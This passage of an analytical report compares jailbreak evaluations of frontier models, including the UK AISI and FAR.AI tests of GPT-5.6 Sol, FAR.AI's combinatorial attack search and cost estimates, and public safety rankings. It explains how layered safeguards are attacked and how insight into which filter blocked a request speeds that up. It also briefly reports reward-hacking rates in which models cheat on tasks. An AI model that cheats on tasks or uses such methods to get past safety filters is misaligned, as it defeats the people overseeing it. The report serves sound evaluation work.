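| The same 50 prompts, after the fixes | 10% | About 20% |

Aspen looks five times as vulnerable as Larch in the first test but half as vulnerable in the second, where it still fails on 955 of the 10,000 prompts. A reader who doesn't know whether the developer has trained its model against the test can't tell which model the bias favors.

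The choice of questions also biases the comparison, because OpenAI picked its 60 questions to cover what its own policies prohibit. Claude could therefore lose points for answering something that Anthropic allows. The questions about the past may be an example.

Anthropic's tests also had biases. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which may have favoured its own models. Most of its tests ran the models in a text-based harness that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Some tests also used prefill, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer, a feature OpenAI's API doesn't offer to outside users.

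Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of what it measured. Results like this deserve more weight than the others because the company's interest and some of the known biases both favored the opposite result. The same goes for OpenAI's correction of its grader, which removed most of its own models' lead.

Even so, each company decided which tests to run and which answers to read by hand. OpenAI's hand check changed its conclusion but didn't produce a corrected score for each model. A neutral body that chose the tests could have reduced this problem. OpenAI similarly suggested that independent testers such as CAISI and UK AISI could help by standardising the tools.

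### What permission adds

An ordinary customer who gets a refusal often can't tell whether the model declined or an outside filter stepped in. With the filters relaxed, a tester can see how the model itself behaves. This is useful to a developer that suspects a rival's model is weak and depends on its filters, or the reverse. Running the same attacks with all the safeguards on would show how much the filters add, but neither company reported doing that.

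Permission also lets testers make harmful requests thousands of times. From outside, Anthropic's simulated conversations about bioweapons would look much like a real attack, and an ordinary customer who ran them could lose their account. Because the testers had permission, they could concentrate on the model without hiding what they were doing.

The company whose models are tested can also learn from the exercise. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's scenarios, including ones on whistleblowing, explored specialised areas that it didn't usually prioritise. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's good reason for sharing tests, which is that there are too many ways to design such scenarios for any single team to cover.

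But the advantage over an ordinary customer was fairly small. OpenAI still worked through a public API, and its report describes no access to Claude's files or to the workings of Anthropic's classifiers. A company can also study rivals' models without an exchange, as Anthropic (2026) did in research that wasn't about jailbreaks. Published in July 2026, it simulated serious misbehaviour by AI agents, using models from six developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

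### No second exchange so far

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have repeated the exchange. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the 2025 report but no second one as of July 2026.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to an agreement to test each other's models. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, gives some of the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data. Such tests could have checked a claim about a rival's current product, but they couldn't have caught a weakness before release.

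The companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a column for investors. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles. One is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. This seems a weak objection to testing models that are already on sale, because any customer can collect their answers. The other is liability. If a rival warns a company in writing about a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. That is a more plausible reason for lawyers to object, but it is still a guess about this deal.

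In September 2026, OpenAI said it was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though there are doubts about how independent those evaluators are and how good their methods are.

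The 2025 scores are now only of historical interest. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports came out, and claimed that it resisted misuse much better than the models Anthropic had tested. By July 2026, Anthropic was running its simulations on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. A developer that cited the 2025 results as evidence about a rival would be relying on tests of models the rival has since replaced, and those tests left out some of the safeguards the models had at the time.

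## Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol that gave opposite results

In July 2026, results on GPT-5.6 Sol came out from two testers independent of OpenAI. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on the model and found no universal jailbreak in cybersecurity or any other area. OpenAI could cite FAR.AI's result to show that its model was secure, and a rival could use UK AISI's to argue the opposite.

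### What UK AISI found

The public account of UK AISI's test is a summary in OpenAI's system card of 9 July. UK AISI's blog had no post on GPT-5.6's safeguards as of late October. A company gains little by reporting that a government body broke its model's safeguards, so the summary is probably accurate, but it omits the number of jailbreaks, their success rates and the exact time each one took.

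The two organisations worked in rounds, in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks "in all rounds thus far". Some let the model carry out long tasks with tools, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. These jailbreaks often took only hours to develop, and the jailbroken model seemed to do as well as before on public tests of hacking ability.

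In a separate test, UK AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. Real networks are larger and more complex than the simulation. OpenAI's summary doesn't say whether anyone ran this test with a jailbroken model.

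UK AISI's testers had information that ordinary attackers lack. They could read the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce. They could also read the reasoning of the safety reasoner, the model that decides whether to block an answer, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each request.

A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose a request has to get past three safeguards, and any rewording has a one in ten chance of getting past each. An attacker who sees only that a request failed will need about 1,000 rewordings, on average, to get past all three. An attacker who can see which safeguard blocked it can work on them one at a time, at about ten tries each, and combine the results, for a total of about 30 tries. Real safeguards are harder to defeat separately, but an outsider would probably still need much longer than UK AISI's "hours".

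Four private testing companies had similar access from 3 June. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before the launch. It is more cautious about UK AISI's findings, saying that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks. UK AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones, which is reasonable because it had found new jailbreaks after each earlier round of fixes.

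### The earlier result on GPT-5.5

UK AISI had also jailbroken the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5*, describes that model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That article and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both report that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long exchanges where the model used tools.

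OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it, so its result applies to GPT-5.5 before the updates.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months later and found no universal jailbreak in that model either. The two testers disagreed in the same way about two models in a row, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Either their methods differ consistently, or OpenAI's fixes caused the different results both times.

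### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues wanted a test they could run the same way on every company's model. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as part of a fictional document. The other 44 disguise the request, put pressure on the model or follow up on its first answer. Most do little alone, so FAR.AI's software combined them.

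Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations. The software chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced jailbreaker chose the other 500, favouring techniques that had worked before.

All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Each model received the same text, sometimes followed by a scripted second message. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because running them on this scale would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The models had no tools and only had to write an answer.

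The test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions that don't mention a harmful purpose, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half state the harmful purpose openly. An attack that worked on every technical question but none of the openly malicious ones would score 50%, well short of the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

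Trying every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the test had three stages:

1. Each attack tried 8 requests in each domain. It went forward in a domain if it worked on at least 4.
2. The surviving attacks tried 24 new requests in that domain and had to work on at least half.
3. Attacks that passed both stages tried all 72 requests in the domain. Those that worked on at least 54 of them (75%) counted as universal jailbreaks.

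The first stage would have wrongly eliminated few attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of working on at least 4 of 8.

In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their highest settings. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a slight disadvantage.

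### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

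The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. If 1.8% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, as with Gemini, the probability of finding none in 1,000 independent attacks would be about one in 77 million. The attacks aren't fully independent because they share techniques, but that can't explain a gap this large.

On the weaker models, expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The expert wasn't trying to break a particular model, and someone who was would probably have done even better. The prices of $58 and $278 therefore overstate the cost for a skilled attacker who has FAR.AI's tools.

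All four models refused nearly all of the 360 requests when Timm and colleagues sent each one ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 requests at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. A comparison without jailbreaks would have made Gemini look as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Filters outside the models probably explain some of the difference. Anthropic's API blocked all of the plain cybersecurity requests before Fable 5 wrote anything. OpenAI's blocked 81% of the technical ones and 94% of the openly malicious ones, while Google's and xAI's blocked none. In biology, where all four companies' APIs blocked at least 80% of plain requests, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. But these filters can't explain all of the difference, because OpenAI's API blocked under 3% of the chemical weapons requests at this stage and FAR.AI still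 found no universal jailbreak there.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information out of Grok "across every domain we tested". In the full results, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

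Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination of these techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard covers only attacks that some companies' safeguards already stop. A model that fails is therefore behind its competitors, but FAR.AI is clear that passing doesn't rule out serious weaknesses. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol could meet the standard even if UK AISI found another universal jailbreak the next day.

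### How FAR.AI put a price on finding nothing

The figures for Grok and Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the money FAR.AI spent on attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By that calculation, FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search for Grok (63 × $58) and about $5,000 on the one for Gemini. The same average can't be calculated for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either model.

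For those models, Timm and colleagues calculated what a hypothetical attacker would spend. The attacker goes through possible attacks in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If an attack works on at least half, the attacker tests it on 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that it is universal, and stops at the first one that passes. Leaving out a correction for attacks that are nearly identical, the expected cost is

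price per attempt × attempts per attack × (attacks tested / universal jailbreaks found)

The last part is the average number of attacks the attacker must go through. When FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, it replaced the zero with 3, because under the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate after 1,000 failures is about 3 in 1,000. So an attacker should expect to go through at least 333 attacks (1,000 / 3). At 103 attempts per attack, that is about 34,000 attempts, so FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 works out to about 41 cents per attempt.

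Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find it. This is too strong because the calculation puts a lower limit on the average cost, and some attackers will spend less than the average. If 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal, about one attacker in ten would find one for $1,400 or less, a tenth of the average cost.

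The estimate also depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had tested 2,000 random attacks and found nothing, the same formula would have given $28,400, even though the model would have been no more secure. The estimate can't rank the models where FAR.AI found nothing, because it is $14,200 for all of them. This applies to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and to Grok and Gemini in biology.

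Timm and colleagues also give the same $14,200 limit for an attacker who skips the quick test and tries every attack on 103 requests. It isn't clear why. By their formula, if almost no attack passed the quick test, the attacker would pay for 8 attempts per attack instead of 103, and the limit would fall to about $1,100. That would still be 19 times the cost for Grok, but it would not support FAR.AI's statement that costs varied by more than a hundredfold.

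The dollar figures for the weaker models also depend heavily on the method. By simple average, cyberattacks are the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok, at $24. With the hypothetical attacker, the same domain costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four in which FAR.AI found anything. The order of the models is much more reliable than the prices. Whichever settings Timm and colleagues used in their calculation, Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini and then the other two.

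### Why the two results differ

Both results could have been true of the same version of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. UK AISI showed that universal jailbreaks of the model existed during its tests, while FAR.AI showed that none of 1,500 particular attacks was a universal jailbreak.

The published accounts establish that the two tests differed in at least these ways:

| | UK AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
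| When | Before the public launch on 9 July | The week of 13 July |
| OpenAI's fixes | Made between rounds of testing | Already in place for the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported |
| Access | Policy wording, the safety reasoner's written reasoning and classifier labels | The API |
| Attacks | Developed by experts, often within hours | Fixed in advance |
| Domains in which it reported results | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and four kinds of weapon |
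| What the model had to do | Included long tasks with tools | Write an answer |
| Threshold for "universal" | Not stated for this model | 75% of the requests in a domain |

We can only infer how much each difference contributed, because nobody has published a test that changed only one of them.

The freedom to adapt an attack was probably the most important difference between the tests. The best evidence for this comes from FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who was asked in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, how hard it is to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He said his team takes "order of weeks" to find a universal jailbreak in models of this kind. So the team that found none for its leaderboard does find them when it has more time and can use methods the leaderboard excludes. Gleave was talking about the strongest models in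 general and didn't give a result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Franco study also supports this. It used attacks that change in response to the model's answers, and its panel of judges confirmed 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, the other model on which FAR.AI found nothing. Those attacks succeeded on individual requests, which is easier than achieving a universal jailbreak.

Privileged access may explain why UK AISI needed hours while FAR.AI needs weeks. But UK AISI's experts may also be more skilled at attacking cybersecurity safeguards, or Gleave may have had harder domains in mind. Separating the effects of access and skill would require the same experts to attack the model with and without the extra information.

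The effect of OpenAI's fixes is harder to assess. They came between the two tests and may have blocked simple attacks as well as the ones UK AISI reported. Nobody has published results for FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on an earlier version, so it is unknown whether those attacks would have worked before the fixes. In earlier rounds, fixes had not stopped UK AISI from jailbreaking the model, so the public product probably still had a universal jailbreak when FAR.AI tested it. This is unproven, because UK AISI has not published a test of the version that went on sale.

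The choice of domain doesn't fully explain the opposite results, because they appear to conflict even in cybersecurity, which both teams tested. They can't conflict in FAR.AI's other four domains, which don't appear in UK AISI's reported jailbreak findings. Cybersecurity may well be the domain where GPT-5.6 Sol is easiest to jailbreak. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Gleave gave a likely reason in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said developers can't block cybersecurity requests as broadly as biology ones, because requests for attack software look much like the ordinary programming work that brings in much of their revenue.

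A looser definition of "universal" probably doesn't explain UK AISI's findings either. Its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all the requests OpenAI supplied, which would meet a 75% threshold on that set. There is no published success rate for its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of them kept working through long tasks, which give the safeguards many chances to intervene. In that respect, UK AISI's test was more demanding than FAR.AI's, which required only a written answer.

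Together, the tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol resists low-effort, ready-made attacks that work on Grok and Gemini, but that a skilled team can break it with enough time or information. If xAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had universal jailbreaks too, it would be right about the version that UK AISI tested. But it would be wrong to conclude that Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally easy to jailbreak, because FAR.AI ran the same search on both and found 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok and none of GPT-5.6 Sol.

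Both results come from tests of the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI released a new version with the same set of safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The July version stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in ChatGPT Work.

### Fortune's comparison with Fable 5

The day after OpenAI published UK AISI's findings, Fortune compared them with the jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June. Kahn (2026), writing with Emily Forlini in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "likely has security vulnerabilities similar to" the one in Fable 5. The headline attributes this to UK AISI, but OpenAI's summary of the agency's findings doesn't mention Fable 5. The body of the article makes clear that Fortune drew the comparison itself, based on the description in the system card.

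The comparison is fair at a general level, because in both cases someone got past safeguards and had the model find software flaws it should not have helped to find.

The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have been much broader, however. Anthropic described the Fable 5 jailbreak as narrow and non-universal, in a statement discussed in evidencetrail's *The Fix Was In*. Katie Moussouris's account of Amazon's report supports this. According to her, the researchers got Fable 5 to repair code, then did several steps by hand. UK AISI's jailbreaks were universal, and some let the model work through long tasks that included exploit development. Gleave said that FAR.AI wouldn't count a jailbreak as universal if it helped to find bugs but not to carry out the rest of an attack. "Similar" therefore understates the difference in breadth, and "at least as severe", the description that accompanies Fortune's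 article online, is closer.

The Fable 5 jailbreak was worse in another respect, because it worked on a product that was already on sale. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol before its public launch, using information that customers don't have, and OpenAI worked on fixes for those jailbreaks before releasing the model. Kahn reports the privileged access and the fixes, and notes that an ordinary user could not easily repeat the work. But the article also says that "users" could get the model to hack into systems autonomously once the guardrails were breached, which nobody had shown for the public product.

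The comparison also doesn't establish how much either jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic argued that other public models could match everything in Amazon's report. No one has published a similar comparison for the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 in UK AISI's simulated network attack, so a jailbreak that preserved its abilities might have given attackers something new, but this is an inference from a test of the model's abilities.

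Stanislav Fort, who founded the AI security company AISLE and used to work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, told Fortune that OpenAI's patches block the attacks UK AISI found but not others of the same kind.

evidencetrail had made a similar comparison in June, using GPT-5.5. It called that model's jailbreak worse than Fable 5's and asked why the government had acted only against Anthropic. It was right about breadth, but UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI's updates and couldn't verify the final version. The government did not leave OpenAI alone for long, either. By the time it lifted the Fable 5 restrictions on 30 June, it had also decided to restrict access to GPT-5.6, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports.

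UK AISI's tests of the two models are the closest thing to a direct comparison. It tested Fable 5 briefly before the launch and made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, whereas it found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round. Fable 5 may have been harder to break, but unless UK AISI had the same time and the same inside information for both models, the difference could instead reflect how thoroughly it was able to test each one.

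## Public rankings and which version of a product they test

Anyone choosing between models in late 2026 could consult several public rankings besides FAR.AI's, which orders four models by the cost of jailbreaking them. Two appeared on 1 December, when the AI security company Gray Swan released its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The industry consortium MLCommons published a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 and version 1.0 in 2026. The three differ in what they measure and in whether they test a company's public service or a copy of the model's files running without any outside filter.

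### What the headline figures measure

Two of Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks test whether jailbreaks can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has run each of them on 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It added these three models in mid-November:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
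| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

One attempt per request is very few. If every chemical weapons request were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts per request would succeed at least once on about 51% of requests to Astra and 95% of requests to Neon. The true figures would be lower because requests vary in difficulty. But persistence does help. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Gray Swan's finding that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

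For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis sends each model harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. It then averages the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first.

A score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones can put a less secure model on top. In an invented example where refusals count double, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 88.7, while one that refuses 90% and answers 95% scores 91.7. The second model ranks higher, though it answers five times as many harmful requests. That order may well be right for a business that needs a helpful model, but it is wrong for somebody asking which model is harder to jailbreak.

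Artificial Analysis also limited the harmful requests to acts that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Amazon's request that Fable 5 repair faulty code has an obvious legitimate use, so the index doesn't cover the kind of borderline case that started the June dispute.

The MLCommons benchmark measures how much worse a model gets under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call this the Resilience Gap:

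Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to jailbreaks

A model can have a small gap because it was unsafe to begin with. If one model's share of safe answers falls from 99% to 90% under attack, its gap is 9 points. If another's falls from 70% to 68%, its gap is only 2 points, but it gives more than three times as many unsafe answers under attack. MLCommons largely avoids this problem by reporting both shares along with the gap.

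In the draft version, MLCommons converted the shares of unsafe answers into five grades, from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than for plain requests, including six that fell by two grades. None got a grade above Good under attack. Good covers about 8% to 23% unsafe answers, so one system with that grade can give unsafe answers about three times as often as another.

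The average rates that Maple and colleagues published for version 1.0 give a gap of 7.6 points. Three of the larger models had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

### Where the attacks come from and who takes part

Gray Swan collects many of its attacks from public contests, which it calls the Arena. Contestants attack models without knowing which company made them, so they can't try less hard against a company they favour. Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported another $300,000 for a new round. The attacks include long conversations as well as single messages, and contestants can adapt them to a model's answers. FAR.AI's leaderboard excluded such adaptive attacks.

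The contests produce their own ranking. In the one that ended on 27 November, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. The Arena counts every user message as an attempt, so an attacker who succeeds on the tenth message of a conversation has a 10% success rate. Another tester might count the whole conversation as one attempt and record a 100% success rate. The Arena's percentages therefore aren't comparable with per-request rates from other studies.

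Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from reading the requests to check whether they are really harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with an older public set. When a tester uses a hosted model, the developer receives every prompt, so the items are not completely private. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 for this reason. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

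The MLCommons draft benchmark takes its 1,200 starting requests from a public practice set but keeps the exact wording of its attacks secret to avoid helping attackers. The attacks use publicly known techniques that either wrap the request in a template, such as a fictional scene, or disguise it with a cipher or a translation. Each attack is a single message, and all the starting requests are in English. The Safety Index combines four public benchmarks with a fifth test that Artificial Analysis wrote itself, which uses common adversarial techniques to try to overcome the model's refusals. A developer could train on the public items in either benchmark, deliberately or by accident.

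Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private tests to AI developers, who might learn from them what sort of attack to expect. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These connections are reasons to look for the same result from a tester without them, though they don't show that OpenAI's good results are wrong.

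Companies that make models also helped shape the other two benchmarks. Artificial Analysis drew up the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and it names 24 other supporting organisations, including Gray Swan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI aren't among the organisations it names. The MLCommons paper has contributors from Google, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as from universities and the research organisation RAND.

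### Whether the rankings agree

The MLCommons results can't be used to check other rankings of the leading hosted models. Both the draft benchmark and version 1.0 covered only open-weight models, so neither ranks Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's flagship models. In the draft results, Goel and colleagues did not name the models they tested, following MLCommons policy for benchmarks still in development. MLCommons also says the draft's grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

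Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis could rank the same two models in opposite orders and both be right, because only the Safety Index penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. A developer that did well in one ranking and badly in the other could quote only the better result.

FAR.AI's results are a better check on Gray Swan's, because both measure how easily attackers get through. Both testers found OpenAI's models harder to jailbreak than Google's. They tested different models four months apart, FAR.AI with fixed attacks and Gray Swan with attacks from its contests, so the agreement suggests a lasting difference between the two companies' safeguards. It doesn't prove that difference, because both testers covered weapons and might have ranked the companies differently in other domains.

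Within Gray Swan's own results, the ranking of models changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. They did worse than OpenAI's newest models on reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. Much of the first press coverage was about reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Both rates are low, but they don't measure how well either model resists jailbreaks.

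*RefusalBench* produced a ranking that looks very different from FAR.AI's. It tested 19 models in May 2026 on identical prompts about biological research, and found that xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing the more dangerous tiers of request while answering the safer ones. Two months later, FAR.AI found a newer Grok the easiest of four models to jailbreak. The results are compatible because a model may handle plain requests well and still comply when somebody disguises a dangerous one.

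MLCommons gave a more general reason for such disagreements when it published a classification of jailbreak techniques in early 2026. It noted that testers often work from informal collections of attacks, so different organisations in effect test against different sets. The classification sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model, which would at least let readers see which kinds a ranking leaves out.

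### Weights, API or app

A model's name can refer to at least three things a tester might attack. The weights are the files containing the trained model, including its tendency to refuse. An API adds whatever filters the host runs on requests and answers. A consumer app usually has its own system prompt as well, and may handle blocked requests differently from the API.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own APIs and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. Its stated aim is to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. The different treatment is fair by that standard, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and run it without filters, but can reach OpenAI's or Anthropic's models only through those companies' filters.

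The same treatment is a poor way to judge how safe a particular deployment is or which developer trained its model better. A hospital that rents an open-weight model from a host with good filters may be much safer than the index suggests. A closed model's higher score doesn't show that its developer trained it better, because the filters may be the main reason for the score. Testing that would require the closed model with its filters off, which an outsider normally can't get.

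Gray Swan's front page labels each model as having closed or open weights. Results for a closed model must come from some kind of hosted service, but Gray Swan could have run an open model itself or used any of several hosts, and the label doesn't show which.

The choice of host can also affect results. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models scored measurably worse than copies that the firm ran itself. Hosts compress the weights to save money, rewrite the software that runs the models, limit the length of answers and sometimes introduce bugs. The index covers tool use, science questions and recall from long documents, so it is not evidence that hosts weaken refusals. But two testers can get different behaviour from nominally the same open-weight model, so a jailbreak test should name the host.

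### Refusals by the model and refusals by a filter

When a hosted product refuses a request, either the model declined or a filter stopped it from answering. The effect on an ordinary user is the same, but the difference matters when judging the product. A developer can change a filter overnight without touching the model, so a score that depends on a filter goes out of date sooner. Anyone who obtains the weights can also run the model without the filter on the developer's servers.

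In *RefusalBench*, models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of biological research prompts. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher on Anthropic's API than elsewhere, though this estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 6 to 78 after allowing for the small number of models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) had the same reason code, which suggested a few stock messages more than responses generated for each request. The study attributed the higher odds more to how the model was accessed than to its weights.

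This inference is reasonable, but stock wording alone isn't conclusive, because developers can also train a model to refuse in set phrases. An API record showing which component blocked the request would be better evidence.

Counting all refusals together is fine for a buyer who wants to know what the public product will do. A test comparing the models themselves should report filter refusals separately. Otherwise, a weak model behind a strict filter could get the same score as a strong model with no filter, even though the weak model would lose nearly all its protection if an attacker found one way past the filter.

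### How fallback moved Fable 5's scores

Fallback makes results harder to count because the product answers with a different model from the one the tester asked for, instead of refusing. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so a tester who read just the answers would have missed it. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had turned fallback on.

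Ordinary capability tests show how much this choice can matter. The benchmarking company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, first with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, then with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives both sets of results:

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
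| Vals Index (a mix of economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

When refusals were counted as failures, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The 37.6-point difference means that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. The same change barely affected Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index, so a reader who saw only that score could easily conclude that fallback doesn't matter.

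Both GPQA scores are fair descriptions of a product, but neither measures what Fable 5 itself can do. The higher score was measured with fallback on, so it includes answers from another model. The lower one was measured with fallback off and counts blocked questions as wrong.

A third option is to score only the tasks that the stronger model handled itself. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports a pass rate of 22.8% for Fable 5 on such tasks, against 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. But the classifiers determined which tasks fell into each group, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

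Jailbreak testers face the same choice. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 disguised harmful requests to a product with fallback. The filter diverts 900 of them to a weaker model, which gives 90 harmful answers. The other 100 reach the stronger model, which gives 20.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the stronger model, out of all requests | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
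| Harmful answers from either model, out of all requests | 110 / 1,000 | 11% |
| Harmful answers from the stronger model, out of the requests that reached it | 20 / 100 | 20% |

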